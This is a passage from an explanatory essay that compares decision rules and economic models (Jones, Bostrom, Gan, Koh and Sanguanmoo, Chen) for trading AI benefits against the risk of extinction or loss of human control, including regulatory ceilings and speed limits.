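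In the earlier example, this method chooses B with rates from 5,000 to 20,000 and C with rates up to 100,000, as the worst-case rule did on its own. If the board has one rate and one probability for each outcome, the method is ordinary expected utility. Unlike a ceiling, Stewart's proposal lets precaution affect the choice only where the board is unsure. A board certain that A's risk was 0.5 per cent and that k was 5,000 would make the broad release.

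The first step of Stewart's method can remove the safest option. Suppose two broad releases rely on different safeguards, and experts agree that exactly one safeguard works but disagree about which. Each release scores 100 if its own safeguard works and −20 if it doesn't. A limited release scores 30 either way. One of the broad releases has an expected score of at least 40 whatever probability the board gives to the first safeguard working, so the limited release is never best. Stewart's method discards it and leaves two options that could each score −20, whereas a board that considered only the worst case would choose the limited release.

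Paul Bartha and his co-authors reverse the order, avoiding catastrophe first and maximising expected utility second. In the original example this leads to C and faces all the objections to strict priority. Stewart designed his order to be acceptable to people who already believe in weighing costs and benefits, and he expects strong believers in precaution to prefer Bartha's. He also suggests a compromise in which the board would use the precaution condition to choose among the options that pass the first step.

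### Which release rules the theorems affect

| Release rule | Result that applies | What the board has to give up |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest risk first, with benefit and severity breaking ties | None | Every trade of risk for benefit |
| Small increases in risk do not count, large ones are forbidden | Stefánsson's first | Transitivity |
| A ceiling on risk, with weighing below it | Stefánsson's second | Judging each release separately |
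| Equally likely catastrophes always count the same | Stewart's first | Preferring the milder catastrophe |
| Large increases in risk are forbidden, with some exceptions | Stewart's second | The exceptions, or the general ban |
| One exchange rate, or a range of them | None | A ban on large increases in risk whatever the benefit |

The second row probably matters most in practice, because developers may judge a release by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to a baseline such as the systems already available. If the baseline is updated with every release, each new system can add a little risk without anyone objecting to the total. Measuring every system against a fixed baseline prevents this, but it makes the rule a ceiling, which belongs in the third row.

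The theorems affect rules about what to choose, not how to decide. A rule of the second kind might require a company to run certain tests before a release, or to show that its safeguards work before anyone has to show that they fail. The company can follow such a rule with any of the orderings in the table. Stefánsson sets these readings of the precautionary principle aside.

The results also do not apply where the board cannot compare likelihoods at all, and they may not apply where it cannot list the possible outcomes. Boyer-Kassem thinks the principle matters most in such cases, and cites work that gives the example of chlorofluorocarbons, which damaged the ozone layer in a way people had not considered when they began using them. Stewart replies that a board needs some description of what might go wrong before precaution can guide it, though the description can be vague and open to revision.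 "Loss of human control" is probably specific enough for his theorems, but they do not cover a danger that nobody has thought of. According to Stefánsson, nobody has yet formulated a plausible and precise decision rule for that situation, cautious or otherwise.

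## Economic models that put growth, long life and extinction on one scale

Governments compare deaths with money when they decide how much to spend on safer roads, and economists have standard figures for doing so. Several recent models apply the same figures to AI. These models use a complete ordering on one cardinal scale, and the exchange rate between benefit and catastrophe comes from assumptions about how much people value consumption and years of life. Small changes in those assumptions greatly change the highest risk of extinction worth taking, which ranges from under 1 per cent to anything short of certainty.

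### How long to run a dangerous AI

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version 2024), the economist Charles Jones models a planner who chooses how many years, T, to run an advanced AI. Each year it runs, consumption per person grows by 10 per cent and humanity faces a 1 per cent chance of extinction. To keep the mathematics simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once, and that the survivors then consume the same amount for ever.

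If consumption today is 1, it becomes e^(gT) after a run of T years, and the probability of survival is e^(−δT), where g is 0.10 and δ is 0.01. Death counts as zero, so the planner maximises

e^(−δT) × u(e^(gT)),

where u gives the utility of a year at each level of consumption. The size of the population and the discount rate multiply both the gains and the losses, so they drop out.

Running the AI slightly longer adds growth at rate g and risks losing everything at rate δ. To compare the two, Jones uses the value of a year of life as a multiple of a year's consumption:

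v(c) = u(c) / (c × u′(c)).

The planner should keep the AI running as long as δ × v(c) is less than g, which here means until v(c) reaches g/δ = 10. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and puts consumption per person at about $40,000, so a year of life is now worth roughly six years' consumption (v ≈ 6). The planner should therefore switch the AI on, and switch it off once a year of life is worth ten years' consumption.

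How long that takes depends on the utility function. With logarithmic utility, u(c) = 6 + log c, and v(c) is the same as u(c). The planner stops when 6 + 0.10T = 10, or in general at

T = 1/δ − 6/g = 100 − 60 = 40 years.

Consumption has then risen by a factor of e⁴, about 55, and the chance of extinction is 1 − e^(−0.4), about 33 per cent.

Logarithmic utility is the γ = 1 case of a family of functions that economists index by a coefficient of risk aversion, γ. The higher γ is, the faster the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. If γ is 2, u(c) = 7 − 1/c, where the 7 makes a year of life worth six years' consumption today, as before. Then v(c) = 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption is 11/7, or about 1.57 times today's level. At 10 per cent growth, consumption reaches that level in only 4.5 years.

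| Risk aversion (γ) | Utility of a year | Best length of run | Consumption afterwards | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 + log c | 40 years | 54.6 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 7 − 1/c | 4.5 years | 1.57 times | 4.4% |
| 3 | 6.5 − 1/(2c²) | 2.4 years | 1.27 times | 2.4% |

These figures match the table in the paper, which rounds the last column to 33, 4 and 2 per cent. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, g/δ is only 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so the planner never switches the AI on under any of the three functions. Jones says that both yearly risks are "completely made up" and that he chose them to show how the trade-off works.

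The logarithmic planner responds to safer AI by running it for so much longer that the total chance of extinction rises. If the yearly risk falls from 1 per cent to half a per cent, the best run lengthens from 40 years to 140, and the total chance of extinction rises from 33 to 50 per cent. As the yearly risk approaches zero, the total approaches 63 per cent. With a γ of 2, halving the yearly risk lengthens the run to only 11 years and raises the total from 4.4 to 5.3 per cent.

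The simple model also leaves out growth from sources other than AI. Suppose consumption would grow by 2 per cent a year without the AI, and the planner discounts the future at 2 per cent. The planner with logarithmic utility then has more to lose and runs the AI for 30 years instead of 40.

### Why the shape of the utility function matters

Life today scores 6 on all three functions. With logarithmic utility, life with 55 times today's consumption scores 10, and a two-thirds chance of it has an expected score of about 6.7, so the 40-year run is better than doing nothing. If γ is 2, no amount of consumption can raise the score above 7, and the expected score of the same run falls to about 4.7, which is worse than life today.

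A utility function with such an upper limit is bounded. As in the earlier discussion of continuity, the limit on benefit also limits the risk that can be justified. With a γ of 2, consumption can add at most one point on top of 6, so no increase in consumption can justify a risk above 1 in 7, or about 14 per cent. With a γ of 3, the highest justifiable risk is 1 in 13.

The exchange rate also changes as people get richer. At today's consumption, a permanent rise of 1 per cent offsets an extinction risk of about 0.17 percentage points. If consumption doubles and γ is 2, a further 1 per cent offsets only 0.08 points, because a year of life is then worth 13 years' consumption. The earlier example of options A, B and C used a fixed rate k, which would be a reasonable approximation for a single release but not for a technology that makes everyone several times richer.

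People who share a utility function can still disagree if they consume different amounts. With a γ of 2 and a yearly extinction risk of 1 per cent, someone who consumes half the American average would want to run the AI for about 11 years, at a total risk of 11 per cent. Someone who consumes twice the average would not want to switch it on. Jones concludes that poorer people generally have more reason to accept such gambles than richer people do. A planner who uses the average person's consumption gets an answer that most of the people affected would not give.

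Jones prefers values of γ above 1, as many macroeconomists do. But it is hard to know how far estimates of γ from ordinary life can be extrapolated. According to Jones, American output per person has grown about 18-fold since 1870. A 55-fold rise is closer to the gap between the United States and the least developed countries today. The choice between γ = 1 and γ = 2 depends on how much such a rise would be worth to people who are already rich.

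### Infinite growth and longer lives

Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a single risk at the moment of adoption. The planner either adopts the AI permanently or never uses it. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. Jones uses the model to find the largest one-time risk at which adoption is still worthwhile.

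With a γ of 2, we can work out the answer by hand. The utility of a year is 7 minus a term that shrinks as consumption grows. Time preference and mortality together discount the future at 2 per cent, so the total without AI is

7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 325.

If AI raises growth to 10 per cent, the total becomes 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.10), or about 341.7. Adoption is worthwhile if the probability of survival times 341.7 is more than 325, which means a risk below 4.9 per cent. A growth singularity, in which consumption becomes infinite immediately, removes the second term. The total is then 350, so the highest acceptable risk rises only to 7.1 per cent.

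Halving the death rate raises the acceptable risk far more. It lowers the discount rate to 1.5 per cent, so with 10 per cent growth the total is about 458 and the highest acceptable risk is 29 per cent.

| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | Singularity | 10% growth, death rate halved | Singularity, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
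| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

With exactly logarithmic utility, a planner would accept any extinction risk short of certainty in exchange for a singularity, a result Jones finds unappealing. The results in the last two columns are harder to dismiss because they depend much less on γ. Jones explains that longer lives are "in the same units" as extinction risk. Both concern whether people are alive, so diminishing returns to consumption hardly affect the comparison.

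This result depends on treating a 10 per cent chance that everybody dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population, because each person faces the same risk in both cases. Jones acknowledges that many people would not treat the two alike, and that a model that gave extra weight to extinction could have lower cutoffs. The halved death rate is also a large assumption, since it means a life expectancy of 200 years.

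Jones (2025) repeated the main findings in slides, where he gave the cutoff for a γ of 2 or 3 as 2 per cent or less. The paper's figure for a γ of 2 is between 4 and 5 per cent, so the slides slightly overstate the case for caution.

Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the highest acceptable risk of extinction. Jones lowers the planner's rate of time preference in the singularity case. If the death rate stays the same, the highest acceptable risk falls from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent with a γ of 2, and from 2.6 to 0.9 per cent with a γ of 3, because extinction would now be a greater loss. If AI halves the death rate, the highest acceptable risk rises above 90 per cent for both values of γ, because future generations would also live longer.

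Part of that increase comes from population growth, since the model keeps the birth rate fixed while fewer people die. Jones therefore checks a case with a constant number of births each year and no discounting. Doubling everyone's life expectancy then justifies a risk of up to 50 per cent. The direction of the result is unchanged, but the 90 per cent figure no longer holds.

### How much to spend on reducing the risk

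Neither of these planners can pay to make the AI safer. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that people will develop AI and asks what share of national income should go towards reducing the danger. He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of a year's output in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent. Many experts think AI is at least as dangerous.

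American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's output per person. How much of this to spend depends on how well the spending works. In the model, the best share of income, s, satisfies

s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of remaining life.

Effectiveness is the percentage fall in risk from a 1 per cent rise in spending. The value of remaining life is about 180 times a year's consumption. With a 1 per cent risk and an effectiveness of only 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8 per cent.

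For his main estimate, Jones assumes a 1 per cent risk of extinction over the next ten years. He also assumes that half of that risk can be removed, and that spending a full year's output would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 per cent of output every year for the ten years, which reduces the risk to 0.67 per cent. This share of output falls to 5.9 per cent if only a fifth of the risk can be removed, and rises to 29.5 per cent if people today also give weight to a future population as large as the present one.

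Jones then ran the model 10 million times with randomly drawn assumptions. The risk without any spending ranged from 0 to 2 per cent, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million. He also varied the share of the risk that spending could remove, how effectively it did so and when the danger would come. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of output. It was at least 1 per cent in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in the remaining third, where the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it.

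How strongly this supports spending depends on how we combine the runs. The average clearly favours spending, because the gains are large when it works. But a planner who required every run to favour a programme could not rank even a small one above none. The runs differ mostly in their factual assumptions, such as how well safety research works, and a small programme would be one way to learn those facts. The model omits this benefit, so the case for spending something is probably stronger than the share of zeros suggests.

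### Launching superintelligence now or never

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom measures outcomes mainly in years of life instead of consumption. He compares launching superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing.

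He adopts a person-affecting stance, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. On this stance, extinction is bad because it cuts short about eight billion lives, and the loss of all later generations does not make it worse. An impersonal stance also counts future people whose existence depends on what we do now.

The first model compares launching immediately with never launching. Bostrom assumes that people now have 40 years left on average. After a successful launch, everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy when

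(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

that is, when x is below about 97 per cent.

This is simple arithmetic, and nearly all the work is done by the ratio of 1,400 to 40. The cutoff changes a great deal under other assumptions that Bostrom considers. For instance, people may care less about years in the distant future, which he models with a discount rate of 3 per cent a year. They may also value the first extra decades of life more than later ones. Bostrom uses a typical estimate from health economics, in which the utility of a life is proportional to its length raised to the power 0.74. His formulas then give these cutoffs for launching now instead of never:

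| Assumptions | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| 1,400 years, all counting equally | 97% |
| Diminishing value of extra years | 93% |
| 3% discounting | 44% |
| 3% discounting and diminishing value | 35% |
| Life expectancy of 60 years instead of 1,400, no discounting | 33% |

The power of 0.74 makes utility concave, so each extra year adds less than the one before, but utility remains unbounded. Bostrom discusses a "full cup" view that is closer to Jones's bounded functions. It holds that dying before about seventy is bad, but living far beyond seventy makes a life little better. On that view, a 30-year-old who expects to reach seventy should accept hardly any risk for a longer life, though she might accept some for a better one.

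Bostrom rejects the full cup idea because he thinks people dislike the thought of extreme old age mainly because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study shows that old people value the time they have left, but it doesn't show that a thousandth year would be worth as much as a fortieth.

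### The option of waiting

The condition behind the 97 per cent figure rules out waiting for the AI to become safer. Bostrom's next model allows it. The risk falls by a fixed percentage each year as safety research advances, while people go on dying at the present rate. It is best to launch when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r),

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch, m₁ is the rate after a successful launch, and r is the rate at which the risk declines. Both death rates are the inverse of life expectancy, so m₀ is 1/40 and m₁ is 1/1,400.

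If the risk is 95 per cent today and falls by 20 per cent a year, launching now would still be better than never launching, but the best plan is to wait about ten years, until the risk is just under 10 per cent. So a planner with the same values can accept a 97 per cent risk in the first model and refuse anything above 10 per cent in the second.

The table, again calculated from Bostrom's formulas, shows how long to wait before the launch if the risk starts at 50 per cent. In the last column, a year of life after the launch is worth twice as much as a year before it.

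| Yearly fall in risk | Life-years only | With 3% discounting | With discounting and better lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | 29 years | Launch now |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 15.3 years | 5.7 years |
| 20% | 7.3 years | 7.8 years | 5.6 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years |

Fast safety research is soon finished, so the wait is short under every set of assumptions. If the research is slow, the length of the wait depends on values. In the first column, a 1 per cent yearly improvement in safety is too small to make up for the people who die while waiting. Discounting shrinks the 1,400 years to the equivalent of about 33, compared with 18 for the life people already have, so hurrying gains much less. Doubling the quality of later life restores the case for an immediate launch.

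Bostrom expects progress to be uneven, because researchers can learn much more once they have the finished system to study and will solve the easiest problems first. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is therefore to develop the system quickly and then pause for a few months or years before deploying it, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". For companies, this means scaling up quickly but delaying release.

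A further version adds safety tests. The planner starts by treating seven levels of risk, from 1 to 99 per cent, as equally likely. A system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk, so a system with a 10 per cent risk passes 90 per cent of the time and one with a 20 per cent risk passes 80 per cent of the time. Such tests can identify a very risky system but can hardly distinguish between these two. The best policy is to launch early after a series of passes and to keep working on the system after failures. Bostrom notes that the tests are useful only if the people in charge let the results change their decision.

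As in Jones's model, people's interests differ. Those who are old, ill or poor gain more from an early launch, and a planner who gives extra weight to the worst off would launch sooner. A medical breakthrough without superintelligence would favour a later launch. If ordinary medicine raised remaining life expectancy from 40 to 200 years, the wait in the first column at 5 per cent yearly progress would grow from 9 years to 37, and the risk at launch would fall from 32 to 8 per cent. Bostrom treats this case as a variation. Some critics consider that a serious gap, because biotechnology is the obvious alternative way to extend lives.

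### Objections to the life-years model

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström first objects that the model leaves out future generations. He cares about them and thinks many other people do too, so the model omits some preferences of existing people as well as the interests of future ones. Bostrom discusses people's concern for others, but only for those already alive, and he thinks old and young people's concern for each other roughly cancels out.

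Even a little concern for future people greatly lowers the risk at which a planner would launch. If the initial risk is 50 per cent and falls by 20 per cent a year, the plan that maximises life expectancy is to launch after 7.3 years, at a risk of 9.8 per cent. If people were willing to give up a tenth of that life expectancy for the sake of later generations, they could wait about 15 years, and the risk would fall to 1.7 per cent. If the risk fell by only 5 per cent a year, the same sacrifice would lower the risk at launch from 32 to 16 per cent. Life expectancy changes slowly around its maximum, so a planner who cares about nothing else takes on a lot of extra risk for a fairly small gain.

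Häggström also doubts that existing people want what the model maximises. He expects that the average person would not accept a 95 per cent, 20 per cent or even 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a life of a thousand years. He offers no survey evidence, but his point has some force against a model that is meant to serve these people's interests. A defender of the model could say that people have not thought the question through. Häggström replies that overriding their wishes on this scale would be unacceptable paternalism.

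Another objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom says that the probability of doom can also stand for the expected share of the population that dies. The first model therefore gives the same score to a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies and to a launch certain to kill 97 per cent of people and give the rest 1,400 years each. Most people would find the second plan monstrous, though the first is arguably worse because it would probably leave nobody to carry on. Bostrom replies with two considerations that are not in the model: killing a random group of people may differ morally from letting a technology develop, even if the numbers are the same, and some people object to unequal outcomes as well as to unequal chances.

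Critics also question whether everyone would get the longer life, and whether death is the worst possible outcome. If only a tenth of people received the treatment, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years and the cutoff would still be 77 per cent, but the other nine-tenths would be taking the risk for no benefit. If a failed launch led to lasting oppression whose harm equalled the value of 1,400 good years, the cutoff would be about 49 per cent.

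Häggström thinks at least a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. We could add future people to the scale by giving extinction a larger penalty, but we can't add a requirement of consent that way. If no gain in life expectancy can make up for a lack of consent, the requirement has strict priority over the whole calculation.

Bostrom has replied to his critics that he was not defending the person-affecting stance as the correct view. He says it may be one component of a more plausible view, or one group in a "moral parliament", where delegates for different moral theories negotiate over what to do. He also says that the 97 per cent condition shows only when a launch would raise life expectancy, not when it would be acceptable. The paper says that the analysis alone does not support any particular policy. Häggström regards such disclaimers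 as a motte-and-bailey tactic, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged.

The disclaimers are clear enough, and working out what one moral view implies is normal practice in philosophy. But Bostrom showed in 2003 that, on an impersonal stance, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely. The hardest part is combining the two stances for someone who gives weight to both, and neither Bostrom's reply nor either model includes a way to do this. Delegates in a moral parliament could reach a decision by bargaining, without agreeing on a common scale.

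### One uncertain scale or several scales

Defenders of a single scale can attribute the spread of answers to uncertainty about parameters. Nobody knows the yearly risk of extinction or how fast safety research will advance, and economists disagree about γ. The usual response is to assign each possibility a probability and take the average. In Jones's simple model, a planner who thinks γ is equally likely to be 1 or 2, and who averages the two utility functions, would choose a run of about 10 years, with a 10 per cent risk of extinction.

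A standard objection to such averages is that different utility functions have no common unit. The objection is weaker than usual here because Jones sets both functions so that death scores 0, life today scores 6, and an extra dollar today is worth the same on both. The planner still has to decide what would make a value of γ correct. If γ describes how much people gain from extra consumption, better evidence could narrow the range, but if people differ in how much they gain, no single value is correct.

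Defenders of partial orderings rank one plan above another only if it ranks higher on every admissible scale. Suppose the yearly risk is known to be 1 per cent and γ may be 1, 2 or 3. For all three values, a run of 2.4 years ranks above any shorter one, and a run of 40 years ranks above any longer one. Between those lengths, longer runs rank higher if γ is 1 (the logarithmic function) but lower if γ is 3, so every length from 2.4 to 40 years is maximal. If the yearly risk might instead be 2 per cent, never switching the AI on is also maximal.

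Each reading fits some parameters better than others. The yearly risk, the rate of growth and the pace of safety research are matters of fact, even if nobody can measure them yet, so it is natural to assign them probabilities. Whether future people count, and how much a thousandth year of life is worth, are not facts of that kind. These assumptions also change Bostrom's answer the most, so evidence about AI alone would still leave a wide range of acceptable risks.

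## Models that keep risk and benefit on separate scales

Jones and Bostrom put growth, longer life and extinction on one scale and look for the option that scores highest. An economist can instead calculate the benefit and risk of each policy separately, discard the dominated policies and leave the choice among the rest to somebody else. The remaining policies, which are A, B and C in the earlier example, form a frontier along which more benefit always comes with more risk.

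Governments can improve on a policy below the frontier without settling on the exchange rate k between risk and benefit. In *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI governance, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue that some "win-win" policies would reduce risk without meaningfully slowing innovation. If they are right, present policy is below the frontier. These policies might still slow innovation slightly, so they may not strictly dominate present policy, but they would be better at almost any exchange rate. Once governments have made all such improvements, they can reduce risk further only by giving up some benefit.

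### Hazard, safety knowledge and two promises

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) applies this approach to the pace of AI development. In its model, a company divides its computing power among serving customers, research that makes its AI more capable, and safety research. The model covers the period from the first AI that fully automates software engineering to an AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months. The catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control.

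Gan measures danger as a hazard, the chance per month that the catastrophe happens if it has not happened yet. Hazards add up over time, and a total of H gives a probability of 1 − e^(−H). For example, a hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives a total of 0.12 and a probability of about 11 per cent. The hazard at any moment is

(state hazard + step hazard) × e^(−S).

State hazard is the danger of having a model of a given capability in use, and it builds up every month. Step hazard is the danger of moving to a stronger model, and it depends on how far capability advances, not on how fast. Adding about 0.69 to S, the stock of safety knowledge, halves the hazard of the current model and of every later one. A company that slows down without learning anything adds risk, because it spends more months exposed to state hazard and still faces the same step hazard.

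A regulator in this model wants to make two promises. One is a ceiling on hazard, which Gan sets at 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6 per cent each. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives a similar example that limits each company to 1 per cent existential risk a month. The group supposes that development at full speed carries a 75 per cent risk of AI takeover, and that regulation could cut this to about 40 per cent while the United States stays ahead of China. A 40 per cent probability corresponds to a total hazard of 0.51, or roughly 1 per cent a month for each of three companies over 18 months.

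The 1 per cent is what the group thinks the country could achieve by itself, not what it considers acceptable. The group calls the figure "enormously high" and points out that American aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure condition per flight-hour.

The other promise is that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months later than it would at full speed. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. Gan treats keeping that lead as a constraint and does not measure how bad losing it would be, so the model includes a third consideration that is on neither scale.

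### How productive safety research has to be

Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. The company has to halve this hazard 5.8 times before the period ends, and nobody knows how fast safety research can do that. As a reference value, Gan assumes that a month of research with 5 per cent of the company's computing power removes 8.3 per cent of all later hazard. Because returns diminish, moving all the computing power into safety research makes learning only 2.74 times as fast, so each halving then takes 2.9 months.

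The company therefore needs at least 17.2 months of learning. It has 30 months, 18 at full speed and 12 of permitted delay. If the productivity of safety research is less than 57 per cent (17.2 divided by 30) of its reference value, the company cannot keep both promises under any rule.

In practice the company needs somewhat more than this, because developing the AI also takes some computing power. Under Gan's main policy, "learn-then-replay", the company spends a year on safety research alone and then follows the full-speed path a year late. Its computing power doubles every six months, so by then the same path takes an eighth of the total instead of half. If all the spare capacity also goes to safety, the company can keep both promises whenever productivity is at least 69 per cent of the reference value. Gan's results do not show whether any policy works between 57 and 69 per cent.

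The regulator has to write the rule before it learns the true productivity. To be sure of keeping both promises with this policy, it needs evidence that rules out every productivity value below 69 per cent, not just an average or best guess.

### Risk and lost services side by side

At 69 per cent productivity, the policy leaves an 8 per cent risk of catastrophe, compared with 75 per cent at full speed. The 75 per cent figure, however, assumes the reference value for productivity. If safety research were half as productive as that, the risk at full speed would be about 94 per cent, so the comparison probably understates how much the policy reduces risk within the model. Customers get nothing for the first 30 months under the policy, but they lose only 13 per cent of the value of AI services over five years because most of that value comes later, when the company has far more computing power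 and better models.

These are Gan's figures for several policies at the reference productivity. In all three replays, the company does only safety research at first, then follows the full-speed path after this delay.

| Policy | Risk of catastrophe | Services lost over five years | Services lost over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| Cheapest replay (7.5 months of safety research first) | 8% | 4.1% | 52% |
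| Usual-share replay (12 months first, then 5% of computing power on safety) | 9% | 4.7% | 51% |
| Spare-compute replay (12 months first, then all spare capacity on safety) | 2% | 13% | 100% |

Gan reports risk and services separately, without converting one into the other. On risk and five-year services, the cheapest replay dominates the usual-share replay, and the other three policies form the frontier. But the usual-share replay is one point ahead on services in the first two years, so if the regulator counts those as a separate concern, neither replay dominates the other. Adding scales tends to leave more policies on the frontier, so dominance gives a regulator less guidance as it keeps more values separate. In this case the ceiling rules out the usual-share replay, which exceeds it.

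The ceiling does little to determine the total risk. A company could also obey it by developing at full pace until its hazard reaches the ceiling, then slowing down just enough to stay there. At the reference productivity, this also meets the deadline but leaves a 64.5 per cent risk of catastrophe. Thirty months at the ceiling would carry a 77.2 per cent risk, so promising to respect the ceiling and meet the deadline does not guarantee a lower risk than developing at full speed.

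At a quarter of the reference productivity, slowing down in this way makes the company more than six years late and even raises the risk, from 97.9 to 98.6 per cent. Full speed then dominates the slower policy, because it carries less risk and gives customers better services sooner.

A ceiling can also rule out the policy with the lowest total risk. Suppose safety research becomes three times as productive as models improve, while half of what researchers learn early on goes out of date. The best time for a year's pause is then month 9, which leaves a total risk of 27 per cent. But with that pause, the last models would exceed a ceiling of 0.15 a month. To stay within the ceiling, the company has to wait until month 13.5, which raises the total risk to 32 per cent.

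### Judgements, not measurements

The 18 months, the 75 and 40 per cent risks and the 12-month lead are judgements by the AI Futures Project, which offered all but the lead "for the sake of example". To derive the reference productivity from these figures, Gan further assumes that a year's pause would reduce the risk from 75 to 40 per cent. The division of computing power and the shape of the returns to safety research are also illustrative.

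Some of these inputs matter less than one might expect. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the risk are between 5 and 10 per cent. With a full-speed risk of 10 per cent, the required productivities are still 57 and 69 per cent, but only because he also lowers the ceiling to 0.0037 a month. Other inputs matter a great deal. If the full-speed period lasts 36 months instead of 18, the five-year loss of services rises from 13 to 43 per cent. If half of early safety knowledge goes out of date, learn-then-replay needs safety research productivity about 7 per cent above the reference value. The algebra is valid for any inputs, but the comparison of 8 with 75 per cent depends on one group's guesses.

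### A limit that works whatever the company knows

Gan assumes that the company follows the rule and does not model the company's motives. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) ask how to regulate a company that may know more than the regulator and want something different. In their model, a technology is either good or bad for society, and nobody is sure which. People learn by scaling it up, which they cannot undo, and by waiting, which delays any gains. The company is too eager to scale up because it gets more of the gains or bears less of the harm than society does.

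Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, of the many ways the regulator could tax or limit the technology, an adaptive speed limit gives the best worst-case guarantee. This limit caps the technology's scale at each date, and the cap moves as the regulator learns more. Whatever the company knows, and however eager it is, society can expect to do at least as well as if the regulator had controlled the technology directly using its own information. No rule can guarantee more, because the company might know nothing the regulator doesn't. The guarantee still holds if the company chooses to stay below the cap, because when even an over-eager company would rather wait, society on average gains from waiting too.

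"Worst case" here refers to the company. The regulator still averages over the chance that the technology is bad, and it measures society's payoff on one cardinal scale. The model therefore keeps different possible companies separate but puts risk and benefit on the same scale.

Their second theorem assumes a finite number of technology levels. It shows that, among rules with this guarantee, only the adaptive speed limit would never give the regulator reason to abandon it later. The regulator has such a reason when another rule dominates the current one, meaning that it does at least as well with every possible company and better with some.

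In this model, a regulator with a complete ordering would choose a hard cap, so a cap is not a sign that someone refuses to trade benefit against catastrophe. The result depends on the company being more eager than society, and a cap cannot correct a company that is too cautious.

### Agreement as an ordering over people

We can also keep the interests of different people separate. The Pareto ordering ranks one policy at least as high as another only if everybody finds it at least as good. It is a partial ordering because two policies are unranked whenever one person prefers the first and another prefers the second. It has the same structure as the ordering produced by a board's set of exchange rates, with a person in place of each rate.

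Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, uses an economic model in which households can veto AI development. AI agents generated nearly all of the paper, and Chen warns in a preface he wrote himself that the proposition about the veto is wrong as stated and holds only without extinction risk. The example here uses his numbers but leaves out extinction.

A typical household consumes 70 units out of every 100, and the owners of private AI companies consume the other 30. A sudden leap in AI would raise the total to 150. There is a 70 per cent chance that the household's share would rise and a 30 per cent chance that it would halve. This is what happens if it halves:

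| | Household | AI owners | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the leap | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| After the leap | 52.5 | 97.5 | 150 |
| After the leap, if the owners pay the household 20 | 72.5 | 77.5 | 150 |

The Pareto ordering does not rank the first two rows against each other, because the household loses and the owners gain. But the owners gain 67.5 and the household loses only 17.5, so the owners could compensate the household and still be better off. Economists call such a change Kaldor–Hicks efficient. Kaldor–Hicks efficiency does not require the owners to pay this compensation, but everyone is better off than before only if they do, as in the third row.

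The household in Chen's model cannot count on a payment or insure itself by buying shares in the private companies, and it is very averse to risk (γ = 10). The leap would raise its average consumption but would still be as bad for it as a certain loss of about 14 per cent of its consumption. If there is a 1 per cent chance of a leap each year, the household is slightly better off permanently giving up 1 per cent of its consumption to block AI. With full insurance, it would consume 50 per cent more in either case and would not use its veto.

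The good case in this example is odd because the household's share rises to 100 per cent, leaving the owners with nothing. Chen does not model whether the owners would want to take that chance.

He does find that growth can make even wasteful compensation effective. Suppose output rises tenfold and the household's share shrinks to a twentieth of its former size. Without help, the household consumes half as much as it did originally. With a 30 per cent tax on the owners, it consumes 3.5 times as much as it did originally, even if more than a quarter of the revenue is wasted.

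The Kaldor–Hicks test ranks outcomes that the Pareto ordering leaves unranked by adding up everyone's consumption, which brings back a single scale. It is also of little use for extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation. Any compensation would have to be paid beforehand, in return for accepting the risk.

A veto fills the same gaps by settling every disagreement in favour of the status quo, much as Bewley's inertia assumption does. Some people would object to a release because it endangers them, and some patients would object to a delay because they may die waiting for a cure. The Pareto ordering treats both objections alike, but under a veto over releases only the first can block a decision.

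### Reading an exchange rate off a choice

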